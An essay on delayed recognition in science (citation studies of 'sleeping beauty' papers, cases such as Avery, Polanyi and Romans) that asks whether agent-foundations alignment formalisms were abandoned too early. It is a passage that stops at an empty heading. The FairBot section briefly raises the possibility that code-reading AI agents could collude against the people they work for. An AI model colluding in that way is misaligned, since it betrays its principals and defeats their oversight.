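# Delayed recognition in science and early verdicts on alignment formalisms

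## The argument from delayed recognition and its terms

Delayed recognition occurs when scientific work gets little notice for years after publication and then comes into wide use. Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity are the standard example. Information scientists trace the pattern through citations and call a paper that shows it a "sleeping beauty", a term that *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) credits to Anthony van Raan.

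When someone proposes to drop a line of research that has produced little, its defenders can point to Mendel's delayed recognition and ask for more time. This defense comes up in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Since the 2010s, a small group of researchers has tried to treat parts of that problem as mathematics. Most of the people and money in the field have gone elsewhere, and the institute best known for the mathematical approach parted with its research team in 2024. Some people in the field now think events have made the approach obsolete. Whether that judgment is premature depends partly on what they mean by calling the approach dead.

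### Alignment formalisms

An alignment formalism is a mathematical framework meant to state or solve part of the alignment problem. It usually describes idealized agents, often with more computing power than any real machine has, and proves theorems about how they reason or choose. Three formalisms matter most here. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced logical induction, a way of giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats each probability as a market price that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) defines a reflective oracle as an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when that program can consult the same device. An assistance game models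 a person and a machine working toward the person's goal, which the machine does not know at the start and has to learn from what the person does.

Logical induction and much of the early work on reflective oracles came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Both topics belong to agent foundations, the search for mathematical accounts of idealized reasoning and decision making. Assistance games came from university research, and their best-known advocate is the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

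### Four meanings of "dead"

A verdict on a formalism is a judgment that it is not worth further work. People can state it openly or express it by withdrawing staff and money. A formalism called "dead" may have been refuted, superseded, abandoned by its authors or merely left unused.

A refuted formalism is one that provably cannot do its job. In 2013 Hutter and colleagues defined a probability distribution over logical sentences that had several attractive properties. Reasoning with it would require a program that at least approximates it, and in the same year Sawin and a co-author proved that no such program exists, so faster computers will not help. The proof also showed that certain requirements on such a method are incompatible. Garrabrant and colleagues made progress by dropping one of them, the requirement that a reasoner approach certainty about a universal claim as it checks more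 and more of the instances. The result was a different formalism, and the 2013 proposal remained refuted.

Supersession is gentler, because the older work remains correct. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015), published a year before logical induction, gives an algorithm for a narrower task. The algorithm assigns probabilities to whether each number in a sequence starts with a 1, when the numbers are so large that nobody can compute their digits. Benford's law, a regularity in the leading digits of many collections of numbers, puts the share at about 30 percent, and a method passes the test if its probabilities converge to that figure, as the 2015 algorithm's do. But logical induction also learns frequencies of this kind, as one of many consequences of a single condition. Someone who wants what the older algorithm offered will now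 get it from logical induction, and this will still be true in ten years. The older algorithm could return if it turned out to do some job better, but then logical induction would never have fully replaced it.

Abandoning a line of research is a decision made by people, who can later regain hope in it. In 2017 MIRI began a set of research directions that it mostly kept unpublished. Three years later its executive director, Nate Soares, reported that they had "largely failed", meaning, as MIRI (2020) quoted him, that neither he nor the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) left open the possibility of carrying some of the theories and insights forward in a different form. The secrecy limits who could revive the work, however, since outsiders cannot rediscover results in papers that MIRI never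 released.

An institution can also abandon work that its researchers continue. MIRI (2024) announced in June that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team because Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about significant results arriving in time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a member of the team who had been out of a job for a little over a month described returning to the research and opening a page for donations. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety still listed agent foundations as a current agenda, along with work on how AI assistants can learn human preferences under uncertainty.

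A merely unused formalism is one in which no one has found a fault. The clearest example is Rolf Landauer's paper on electrical conductance. According to Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince*, the paper languished after publication until experimenters in the 1980s began making devices in which electrons behave as his analysis assumes. In 1988 two groups discovered that the conductance of such devices comes in fixed steps, and the paper has since received more than 3,000 citations. The theory had not changed, but the devices provided an enabling condition, meaning something outside an idea, such as hardware, data or another theory, that people need before they can use it.

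Reflective oracles may be a small example of delayed recognition in alignment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which concerns agents that must predict a world containing themselves and other learners, relates its new oracle to them. The 2026 paper that supplied the definition above uses them to extend Solomonoff induction, an idealized theory of prediction. Both works are theoretical, so the revival is among theorists and has not yet reached anyone building AI systems.

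People can take up an abandoned or unused idea later because they change their minds or their circumstances change. But waiting cannot undo an impossibility proof, and it does not make a replaced method better than its replacement. Mendel's late recognition therefore does not answer a critic who has such a proof.

### Neglect, dismissal and late success

Landauer's paper had few applications. Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, had a harder time because scientists had considered and rejected them. A newspaper profile of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, excerpted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, describes neural networks in the 1980s as practically a dead field, which scientists considered taboo after early versions had failed to impress.

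Dismissing an idea, unlike ignoring it, involves a judgment against it. An informed dismissal is some evidence against the idea, because the people who made it presumably had reasons. Silence is much weaker evidence, since it may mean only that nobody read the paper. Citation counts do not distinguish dismissed papers from ignored ones. A paper can go largely uncited for decades without anyone having judged it, so the number of sleeping beauties is not a count of mistaken verdicts. MIRI's 2024 decision is hard to classify as either, because it was a verdict by people who knew the work well, but the reason they gave was about time and included no objection to the mathematics.

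Recognition, meaning that people use a piece of work, is different from vindication, meaning that the work was right or useful for its purpose. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* selects its cases by citation history, which measures recognition. Scientists also cite papers to attack them or because a topic has become fashionable.

Vindicating an alignment formalism means showing both that its mathematics is correct and that it is useful, because a theorem can be correct from the start and never help anyone. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes a result by six authors, including Yudkowsky, about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. Their program FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. They proved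 that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, and that FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that betrays it. Other researchers have since checked cooperation proofs of this type by computer, so the mathematics is sound. Whether the theorem is useful for alignment is a separate question. Levine presents it as a proof of concept and warns that AI agents able to read each other's code might also collude against the people they work for.

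### The argument for waiting

In premises, the argument from delayed recognition is this:

1. Important work sometimes wins recognition only after long neglect.
2. Experts in AI have confidently dismissed ideas that later succeeded.
3. Alignment formalisms resemble the ideas in those cases.
4. A wrong early verdict on a formalism costs more than waiting does.

Therefore, people should postpone their verdicts on alignment formalisms.

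Different evidence bears on each premise. Citation studies measure how often neglected papers recover, where premise 1 has only the word "sometimes". Premise 2 can be checked against the history of AI, especially that of neural networks and probabilistic reasoning, which both spent years out of favor. Premise 3 claims a similarity, which can be tested by comparing those histories with what has happened to the formalisms since 2016. Premise 4 depends on how many researchers there are, what else they could be doing and how much time remains.

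Mendel's case alone is enough to establish premise 1, and the case of neural networks is enough to establish premise 2. The defender still has to show that alignment formalisms resemble these cases. The most interesting argument for the resemblance is that the missing enabling condition might be advanced AI itself. Formalisms describe idealized agents, present systems match the descriptions poorly, and more capable systems may match them better. Levine gives the example of games between players who can read each other's source code. These games have little to do with people, who cannot be transparent in that way, but they are a natural model for AI agents that do business with one another. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program would need some degree of confidence about what the program will do before any proof is available, and logical induction gives a precise account of that kind of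 confidence.

The defender can argue that the research takes few resources to keep going and would be harder to restart. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety, eight of them at active organizations it classes under agent foundations. (The estimates are rough and mostly miss independent researchers.) A team that loses its host organization may be slow to find another. A commenter on MIRI's (2024) newsletter on the forum LessWrong wrote that a network set up on behalf of several former MIRI researchers had won only relatively small amounts of funding. Another had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, arguing that the research should be ready in case AI systems can soon help carry it out. If they can, the decades that past ideas went unrecognized may be a poor guide to how long a formalism would need.

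### The argument against waiting

A critic can accept premise 1 as worded and still deny that it supports much. Glänzel, in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, holds that actual cases are rare, though scientists can easily name one. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan reports from his earlier work that a paper in deep sleep, with almost no citations, becomes much less likely to awaken as the sleep goes on. The length of the sleep matters less for papers with a few citations, and a formalism with a small but steady following may belong with those. Still, each further year without use should normally lower one's hopes for an idea, and the argument from delayed recognition gives those years no weight.

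The same rarity leaves a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. Premise 4 compares the loss from a wrong verdict with the loss from waiting, but nobody knows in advance which verdicts are wrong, so the right ones have to be postponed too. If one verdict in fifty is wrong, and the loss from a wrong verdict is ten times the loss from keeping a formalism going, then premise 4 is true, but postponing all fifty verdicts loses five times what it saves. If the ratio is a hundred to one, postponement saves more than it loses. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate where the two sides disagree. Defenders think the stakes in alignment are high enough to outweigh the low probability that a verdict is wrong, and critics doubt that the formalisms would affect those stakes even if they flourished.

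Famous cases of delayed recognition create a further difficulty for the defender. Nobody had to fund Mendel's program through decades of neglect; his paper sat in libraries until other botanists reached similar results and found it. Published mathematics remains usable for at least as long. To the extent that such cases support premise 1, they suggest that a wrong verdict on published work causes a delay but seldom a permanent loss, which weakens premise 4. Neural networks are a better example for the defender, because LeCun and others kept working on them while the field was out of favor.

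Neural networks give less support to premise 3. People could train and measure even the disappointing early ones, and more data and faster machines made their successors better. Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to hold. It is hard to see what hardware would do for logical induction what the devices of the 1980s did for Landauer. The suggestion that advanced AI will do this is a forecast with little support so far.

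People and time are also scarce. Eight posts are a small share of 600, but 600 is a small workforce for all of technical AI safety, and a mathematician who spends five years on an unused formalism is not spending them on systems that companies are already deploying. MIRI's objection about time would hold even if agent foundations were certain to succeed eventually, because a framework that matures after advanced AI has arrived comes too late to guide how people build it.

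A commenter on LessWrong applied this objection to MIRI itself, which now campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. The commenter asked why MIRI would drop the researchers when a halt is worth most if somebody uses the extra time for research. Someone writing as a member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The same person considered the existence of agent foundations "net-positive". That position is consistent, and it shows that the argument's conclusion covers two separate decisions, whether to declare a formalism dead and whom to pay. An organization can put off the first indefinitely but not the second, and withdrawing money is a verdict whether or not the organization thinks the work is worthless.

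## How often neglected papers are recognized late

We need a number to replace the "sometimes" in Premise 1 of the argument for waiting. Information scientists' estimates range from less than 1 paper in 10,000 to nearly 3 in 100, and most of that spread comes from calculating different proportions. Researchers can measure the share of all papers that succeed late, the share of neglected papers that later succeed, or the share of successful papers that were neglected at first. Someone deciding whether to give up on a neglected idea needs the second figure, and the others can mislead them badly.

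### The papers of 1980

In *Better late than never?* (2003), Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs counted citations through 2000 for about 450,000 papers from the 1980 volume of the Science Citation Index, a database that records which papers cite which. By then, 21.5 percent had received none.

Papers that are cited usually receive their first citation quickly. Of the papers with at least one citation by 2000, 76 percent had it within three years, about 88 percent within five and about 97 percent within ten. Calculations from the same data show that about 47 percent of the papers still uncited after three years received a citation by 2000, as did 30 percent of those uncited after five years and 10 percent of those uncited after ten. The study at one point gives these chances as 24, 12 and 3 percent, but those figures are the shares of eventually cited papers that waited more than three, five and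 ten years for their first citation.

But a first citation is only slight recognition. Of the papers with no citations in their first five years, only 0.3 percent later received more than 15, compared with 25 percent of all papers.

To find substantial late successes, Glänzel and colleagues looked for papers with at most one citation in their first three years that by 2000 had at least 50 citations and ten times the average for their journal. Sixty papers qualified. With a stricter test of neglect, at most two citations in five years, the number fell to 16. Glänzel and Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, summarized the work in 2004 as 60 papers out of 450,000, or 1.3 per 10,000. (They describe the neglect as lasting up to five years, but 60 is the three-year count. The five-year count gives about 0.4 per 10,000.)

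That is a share of all papers, including the many that were not neglected. About 180,000 of the 450,000 had no citations after three years, so the rate among neglected papers was at most 3.3 per 10,000.

The study examined 15 of the 60 papers closely. One, on how soil holds water, had no citations by the end of 1982 and 1,151 by 2000, and its method has become a standard in soil science. Another, a psychology paper on statistical models, only appeared to have been neglected. Social scientists had cited it often since 1981, but in journals covered by a different index. Most of the researchers who wrote the 15 papers had also written others that were noticed at the normal speed, so the neglect was usually specific to the paper rather than to the researcher.

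### Length and depth of sleep

A year later, van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, counted late successes at many settings of three variables. The length of the sleep ran from five to ten years. A deep sleep meant at most one citation a year on average, and a less deep sleep meant between one and two. The awakening intensity was the number of citations in the four years after the sleep. He left out citations by a paper's own authors. For the roughly 1,000,000 papers of 1988, with a sleep of ten years, he found these numbers:

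| Citations in the four years after the sleep | Papers after a deep sleep | Papers after a less deep sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 41 | 276 |
| 31–40 | 6 | 29 |
| 41–50 | 0 | 5 |
| 51–60 | 1 | 0 |
| more than 60 | 0 | 1 |

48 papers awoke from a deep sleep, about 0.5 per 10,000, and 311 from a less deep one. The most extreme case in the data was a 1986 supergravity paper by Larry Romans, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four.

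Van Raan summarized his counts in a formula:

$$N \propto s^{-2.7} \cdot c^{\,2.5} \cdot w^{-6.6}$$

N is the number of sleeping beauties, s the length of the sleep in years, c the citations during the sleep and w the citations during the awakening. Papers with twice as many citations during the awakening are about a hundred times rarer.

The effect of sleep length depends on what c stands for, and van Raan is not clear about it. He defines c as the total number of citations over the whole sleep. On that reading, a paper that sleeps twice as long at the same yearly citation rate also has twice the c, and the two effects nearly cancel. Since 2^−2.7 times 2^2.5 is 0.87, doubling the sleep would reduce the number of sleeping beauties by only 13 percent. If c is a yearly rate, doubling the sleep at that rate would reduce the number by 85 percent.

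He almost certainly needs the yearly rate, because he got the exponent for length by comparing five-year sleepers that had up to 5 citations with ten-year sleepers that had up to 10, which is at most one citation a year in both cases. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) explicitly defines the depth of sleep as a yearly rate. For the publication years that the 2004 study covered, it reports an exponent of −2.5, close to the original −2.7.

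Even so, the formula only counts papers. The chance that a sleeping paper will awaken also depends on how many papers are asleep, and van Raan supplied those totals in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*. There a paper counts as awake if it averages at least five citations a year for the ten years after its sleep. For physics, his counts work out as follows:

| Citations per year during the sleep | Awoke after five years | Awoke after ten years |
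|---|---|---|
| none | 71 of 653,483 (1.1 per 10,000) | 3 of 330,189 (0.09 per 10,000) |
| at most 0.5 | 453 of 1,181,271 (3.8 per 10,000) | 125 of 845,821 (1.5 per 10,000) |
| at most 1 | 1,801 of 1,522,091 (11.8 per 10,000) | 389 of 1,035,533 (3.8 per 10,000) |

Among papers with at most one citation a year, those that slept five years longer were about a third as likely to awaken. Among papers with no citations, they were about a twelfth as likely, though that figure rests on just three papers and the two groups cover somewhat different publication years. The contrast supports van Raan's remark that length matters less when the sleep is lighter. His formula cannot express this because it uses the same exponent of s at every depth.

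The rates in other fields are similar. In chemistry, 2.3 per 10,000 papers awoke after ten years with at most one citation a year, as did 3.2 per 10,000 in engineering and computer science. Few of these papers became heavily cited. Of the 389 physics papers, 41 averaged at least ten citations a year afterward, seven averaged at least 20, and none reached 50.

The medical study asked the same question about a shorter sleep. Van Raan and Winnink found 5,247 papers that had at most one citation a year for five years and then at least five a year for the next five. Another 4,281,407 papers had equally quiet beginnings and did not awaken. They put the chance at about one in a thousand, or more exactly 12 per 10,000, nearly the same as for physics papers after five years. The papers that did awaken often went far. Of those published in 2000, 57 percent ended up among the most cited tenth of that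 year's medical papers. (Some of this follows from the definition, since a paper needs at least 25 citations in five years to qualify.)

The share of medical papers that awoke after a five-year sleep doubled between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, but by 2007 it had fallen back to about its level twenty years earlier. Long sleeps have become rarer compared with short ones. The researchers suspect that easier access to papers ended the rise.

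### The beauty coefficient

All these counts depend on cutoffs that the researchers chose. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, Qing Ke and colleagues replaced the cutoffs with a single number, the beauty coefficient B, which anyone can compute from a paper's yearly citations. Plot the citations against the paper's age, and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. For each year up to that peak, take the height of the line minus the actual citations, and divide the difference by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. B is the sum of the results:

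$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

Here c_t is the number of citations at age t, ℓ_t is the height of the line at that age, and t_m is the age at the peak.

Suppose a paper gets no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, every divisor is 1, and B is 90. A paper whose citations rise by 2 a year stays on the line, so its B is 0. A few early citations lower B a lot. If the first paper had received 2 citations in each of its quiet years, the line would be slightly flatter, every divisor would be 2, and B would fall to 40.5.

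When a paper has no citations before its peak year, B equals half the peak's citation count multiplied by one less than the number of years from publication to the peak. A value of 90 can then come from 20 citations in year 10 or from 2 citations in year 91. Because B combines how late the attention came with how much of it there was, a reader who sees only B cannot tell these two cases apart.

Ke and colleagues computed B for 22,379,244 papers in the natural and social sciences, published between 1900 and 2011. The great majority have low values. The number of papers falls smoothly as B rises over several orders of magnitude, with no gap or bump separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. The top 1 percent begins at a B of about 33, and the top 1,000 papers at about 318.

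H. Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption has the highest value, 11,600, and awoke in 2002. (The awakening year is the one in which the citation curve lies farthest from the straight line.) Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to sets of points, a source of the statistical method now called principal component analysis, slept the longest of the top 15. It also awoke in 2002, after 101 years. E. B. Wilson's 1927 paper on estimating proportions slept for 72 years.

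A paper can be well known while it is "asleep." The list also includes the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete, with an awakening in 1994. Physicists already knew the paper well, and Niels Bohr had published a reply within months, but for a long time it received few citations compared with now.

Most papers in the top 0.1 percent come from subfields of physics, chemistry and mathematics or from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Statistics and medicine, which earlier studies had not singled out, also rank high. About 80 percent of the top 1,000 papers get at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines, which may help explain why they were eventually recognized.

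### Computer science and mathematics

Dey, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science*, started with more than two million papers and kept the 178,383 that had at least 20 citations by 2011. They called a paper a sleeping beauty if its yearly citations, after some smoothing, stayed below a fifth of their eventual peak for the first ten years. They found 5,086 sleeping beauties, or 2.85 percent of the papers they kept.

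This rate is much higher than the earlier ones, largely because only successful papers could enter the sample. The test of sleep is also looser than van Raan's because it is relative to a paper's peak, so a paper that later became very popular could have several citations a year and still count as asleep. Dey and colleagues checked that none of their sleeping beauties had more than 50 citations in its first ten years, but that limit allows an average of five a year, which van Raan would call awake.

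They then ran two earlier methods on the same 178,383 papers. One identified 38,570 sleeping beauties, only 465 of which were also on their own list. The other identified 169,209, or 95 percent of the dataset. A definition that counts nearly every well-cited paper as a sleeping beauty is not much use. Any such percentage depends heavily on the definition used, so quoting it without the definition can mislead.

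Comparisons between subfields are safer because they use the same definition. Late successes made up 0.69 percent of all papers in algorithms and theory, compared with 0.21 percent in artificial intelligence and 0.23 percent in machine learning and pattern recognition. Theory also produced many of the 518 papers that were recognized only after more than 30 years, and theory and scientific computing together accounted for about half of them.

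Mathematics papers are also slow to be cited. In the 1980 data, Glänzel and colleagues found that a third of mathematics papers still had no citations by 2000, against 13 percent in biomedical research. Of the mathematics papers that did get cited, only 60 percent had their first citation within three years. Three years without citations are therefore weaker evidence against a mathematics paper than against a biomedical one. They are still some evidence, and Glänzel and colleagues conclude that late success remained the exception in every field.

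Dey and colleagues also tried to predict which papers would become sleeping beauties. They trained a classifier on facts such as where a paper appeared, how often other work cited its authors and how many subfields its citations came from. With information from 1980, it identified 45 percent of the sleeping beauties, and 73 percent of the papers it flagged were sleeping beauties.

Half of the papers in the test were sleeping beauties, compared with 2.85 percent of the full dataset. At that lower share, the same error rates would mean that only about 1 in 13 flagged papers was a sleeping beauty. The papers were also published between 1960 and 1980, so some had been out for twenty years when the prediction was made. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a sleeping beauty can be identified when it is published.

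### "Rare" and "not exceptional"

Glänzel and Garfield called delayed recognition rare, and Ke and colleagues concluded that it is not exceptional. Others have read the second conclusion as correcting the first. Cressey's *‘Sleeping beauty’ papers slumber for decades* (2015) quotes the information scientist Dashun Wang saying that sleeping beauties are "not as rare as we had previously thought". Works in Progress' *From the vault* presents Ke and colleagues' 2015 study as raising van Raan's estimate, which it gives as about 0.01 percent of papers.

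The two conclusions are compatible. Glänzel and Garfield counted the papers beyond a threshold, while Ke and colleagues described the shape of a distribution and found no natural place to put one. Extreme cases can be rare even when a distribution has no natural cutoff. Van Raan reported both a continuous distribution and the rarity of such papers in 2004, when he thought that even 1,000 mild sleeping beauties a year was not much among a million papers.

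Counting late-recognized papers with B still requires choosing a cutoff, as Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2020) point out in *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective*, though they consider this flexibility a strength. Taking the top 1,000 papers gives a rate of 0.45 per 10,000, and taking the top 1 percent gives 100 per 10,000 by construction. The 1 percent cutoff includes papers that received very little late recognition. A paper with no citations for 14 years and five in year 15 has a B of 35, which is enough to qualify, and a paper with a single citation after 68 years also qualifies.

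The main rates look much less contradictory when the denominators stand beside them:

| Source | Out of | What counts as late recognition | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Raan | all papers of 1988 | at most 1 citation a year for ten years, then more than 20 in four | 0.5 |
| Glänzel and colleagues | all papers of 1980 | at most 1 citation in three years, then at least 50 and ten times the journal's average | 1.3 |
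| *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* | physics papers after ten quiet years | at least 5 citations a year for ten years | 3.8 |
| van Raan and Winnink | medical papers after five quiet years | at least 5 citations a year for five years | 12 |
| Dey and colleagues | computer science papers with at least 20 citations | citations below a fifth of their peak for ten years | 285 |

Unlike the two rows above it, the last row covers only papers already known to have succeeded, and gives the share that were slow to do so. Zhao and colleagues got a similar figure for pairs of papers that other papers cite together. Of 51,613 pairs that came to be cited together often, 1,196 (2.3 percent) had first gone at least ten years with almost no joint citations. People who collect stories of late success are looking at this kind of number because they start from the successes, whereas someone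 with a neglected paper does not yet know whether it will succeed.

The relevant rates for that person are 3.8 and 12 per 10,000, far below the one wrong verdict in fifty in the previous section's invented example. At 12 per 10,000, postponing every verdict is worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong one is more than about 800 times the resources needed to keep a line of work going, compared with 50 times in that example. This assumes that dropping a formalism is like ignoring a paper, a large assumption that needs its own examination.

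Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Cressey that he would expect a paper with no citations after ten years never to be cited. In the 1980 data, about nine in ten such papers were still uncited after another ten years.

### What the counts leave out

Ke and colleagues excluded papers that had never been cited, which were about 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in their database, or 36 percent. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), which uses B to measure delayed recognition, also excludes uncited papers. This makes sense for studying the shape of citation histories, but uncited papers are the clearest failures, and leaving them out makes late recognition look more likely than it is. If they are included, the top 1 percent by B becomes the top 0.64 percent of all papers in the database.

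Growth in the literature also raises the numbers, because more papers produce more citations. Van Raan's database held 656,991 papers from 1980 and 1,046,839 from 2000, and he adjusted his counts for this growth. B contains no such adjustment, so a peak of 20 citations counts the same in 1955 as in 2005. Thirteen of the 15 papers with the highest B awoke in 1994 or later, probably in part because scientists now publish more papers.

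Growth does not fully explain this. Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping each paper's citation total and letting no paper cite a later one. The highest B in the reshuffled data was 30, whereas a 1951 paper on magnetic compounds has a B of 1,722 in the real data.

Other omissions make late recognition look rarer than it is. Inventors sometimes use a paper before scientists take it up. Of the 5,247 medical sleepers, 313 were cited in a patent within five years of publication, while researchers were still ignoring them. Studies also have to stop counting citations at some point, and they treat any paper that awakens later as never recognized. A study that tracked Freundlich's paper for twenty years, or even ninety, would have made this mistake.

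Self-citations can change whether a single paper counts as delayed. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) shows this with the 1980 essay in which Garfield introduced the term "delayed recognition". Garfield's rule, which counts self-citations, requires a delayed paper to have at most ten citations in its first decade and ten times as many by age 20. His essay fails the rule because it had 21 citations by the end of 1990, but it exceeded the first-decade limit only because 16 of them were his own.

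Excluding self-citations, the essay had ten citations by the end of 2004 and 20 between 2007 and 2010. Mir and Ausloos count that as an awakening after 28 years by van Raan's criteria. It is marginal, because 20 citations in four years is one short of the lowest row in his 1988 table. They calculate a B of about 145 or 160, depending on which of two equal peaks one uses, and either value puts the essay well inside the top 1 percent. The awakening began in 2007, three years after Garfield and Glänzel published their doubts about delayed recognition.

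## Why recognition comes late

The rates of late recognition are averages over papers that went unnoticed for very different reasons. Many of those papers were wrong or added little, and more time would not have helped them. When a neglected paper does contain something important, the delay has at least four possible causes. The idea may be premature, so that nobody can yet connect it to accepted knowledge. Scientists may understand it and resist it. The people who could use it may never see it, because it was published somewhere they do not read. Or they may lack something they need to use it, such as a fast enough computer. These causes often overlap, but they call for different responses, and only some go away with time.

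### Premature ideas

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. He wanted a criterion other than the discovery's failure to make an impact, because otherwise "premature" would just mean "ignored".

His main example is Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA can carry a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Biologists then believed that DNA repeated the same four units in a fixed order, so it could hold no more information than starch. Geneticists knew about Avery's result but could do little with it. At a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave it more than a passing reference.

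By then Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species, so DNA might not be monotonous after all. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase reported that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 percent of its DNA enters and at least 80 percent of its protein stays outside. Biologists were convinced almost at once. Up to a fifth of the protein could still have entered, so they were probably persuaded in large part by what they had learned about DNA since 1944.

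Not everyone accepts Stent's account of Avery. Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, points out that other microbiologists quickly repeated the work, while protein chemists argued that traces of protein in the extract might be responsible for the result. Most geneticists studied higher organisms and did not know enough biochemistry to judge that objection. On this account, the delay came partly from resistance and partly from a gap between specialties.

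Larry Romans's 1986 paper on supergravity, the most extreme case in van Raan's 2004 study, is a cleaner example. Supergravity theories combine gravity with supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between the particles of matter and the particles that carry forces. Romans worked out a ten-dimensional version with an extra constant. Physicists hoped to derive such theories from string theory, but knew of nothing in it that would produce this constant. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski showed that certain extended objects, on which strings can end, carry a kind of charge whose source string theorists had been unable to identify. Some of these objects act as walls, and Romans's constant takes different values on either side of them. This link to string theory was the missing step between his theory and accepted knowledge.

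Van Raan consulted both physicists and concluded that the paper had been ahead of its time. But Polchinski had already rediscovered the phenomenon when a colleague remembered the old paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute in Santa Barbara. Physicists would therefore have had the idea in 1995 even if Romans had never published, and the neglect may have harmed him more than it harmed the field.

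### Resisted ideas

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published a study in *Science* of how scientists themselves resist discoveries. According to Mir and Ausloos's summary, he traced this resistance to conflict with the prevailing science, professional specialization and the standing of the discoverer. In one of Barber's stories, the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh submitted a paper to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, but his name somehow came off it. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found that it had merit after all when they learned who had written it.

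Such stories may exaggerate how much an author's reputation matters. A 1970 study by the sociologist Stephen Cole, which Mir and Ausloos also describe, found that a paper's quality determines its reception, although the author's reputation has some effect.

Michael Polanyi's theory of adsorption, the sticking of gases to solid surfaces, met resistance on theoretical grounds. Between 1914 and 1916 he proposed that the force on a gas molecule depends only on its position, not on nearby molecules. According to Stent, Polanyi had strong experimental evidence. But physicists had just discovered the role of electrical forces in matter, and if those forces caused adsorption, the molecules ought to affect one another. Leading authorities considered the theory ridiculous. Polanyi believed that defending it would have ended his career if he had not also published more acceptable work.

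In the 1930s a new quantum theory of the forces between molecules removed the objection to Polanyi's theory. Scientists did not rediscover his theory until about twenty years later, in the 1950s, because nobody went back to check whether the objection still held.

Stent's definition of prematurity covers both a result that accepted knowledge cannot explain, like Avery's, and one that accepted knowledge appears to rule out, like Polanyi's. The difference matters because an apparent contradiction gives critics a specific objection, which the idea's defenders can try to answer.

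Polanyi defended the scientists who had rejected him. He thought research needs a shared view of how nature works, and that scientists have to presume evidence against this view is wrong, even when they cannot explain it away. Hook agrees, and his examples include claims that deserved rejection. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, and trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. Martin Fleischmann's announcement of nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures got immense attention, but nearly everyone who tried to reproduce the result failed.

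Robin Warren and Barry Marshall had better luck with their proposal that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which most doctors blamed on acid. Hook considers the initial skepticism reasonable. Doctors' skepticism faded after trials showed that ulcers rarely returned once antibiotics had eliminated the bacterium.

### Overlooked papers

Some papers reach the wrong readers. The best statistical evidence for this is in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, which reports that most of the top sleeping beauties get their citations mainly from other fields. Papers with lower beauty coefficients get a much smaller share of their citations from outside their own field.

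In 1977, Wayne Zachary published a paper in an anthropology journal about a university karate club that split in two after a dispute. He had recorded the members' friendships and used them to predict which side each member would join. Hardly anyone noticed the paper for about 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman tested a method for finding communities in networks on Zachary's data, which became a standard benchmark in network science.

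However, it is not clear that anyone overlooked Zachary's paper in 1977. Few people then used computers to look for communities in networks, so most of its eventual users did not yet exist. A large share of citations from other fields therefore doesn't show whether potential users missed a paper or had yet to appear. There is also a selection effect. A very high beauty coefficient usually requires a very high citation peak, which a paper from a small field can reach only if a larger field adopts it. Ke and colleagues themselves present discovery by another discipline as only a partial explanation for delayed recognition.

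They also found that the top sleeping beauties in physics fall into a small number of topics, and that papers on the same topic have very similar citation histories. That these papers awaken together suggests that something changed for the whole topic, because if physicists had missed them one by one, they should have rediscovered them at scattered times.

### Missing enabling conditions

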